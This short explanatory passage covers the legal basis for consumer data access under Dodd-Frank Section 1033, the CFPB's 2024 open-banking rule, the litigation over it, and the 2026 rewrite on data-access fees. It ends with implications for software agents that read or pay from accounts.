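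Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to give consumers their account information on request. The Act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual, though Congress had human and corporate agents in mind. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share this data for free with companies the customer had authorised. Banks sued, the CFPB decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal judge blocked enforcement of the existing rule in the meantime.

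In August 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing the CFPB's new proposal, according to *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026). *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the bureau was moving to lift the ban on data-access fees. Experts expected either banks or fintech companies to sue, depending on how the fees worked (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

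Even the 2024 rule gave customers only a right to share information, not to have outside software make payments. US law therefore gives the argument for customer choice firmer support when an agent reads an account than when it pays from one. High fees could weaken that argument for reading too, and might push some customers back to sharing their passwords.
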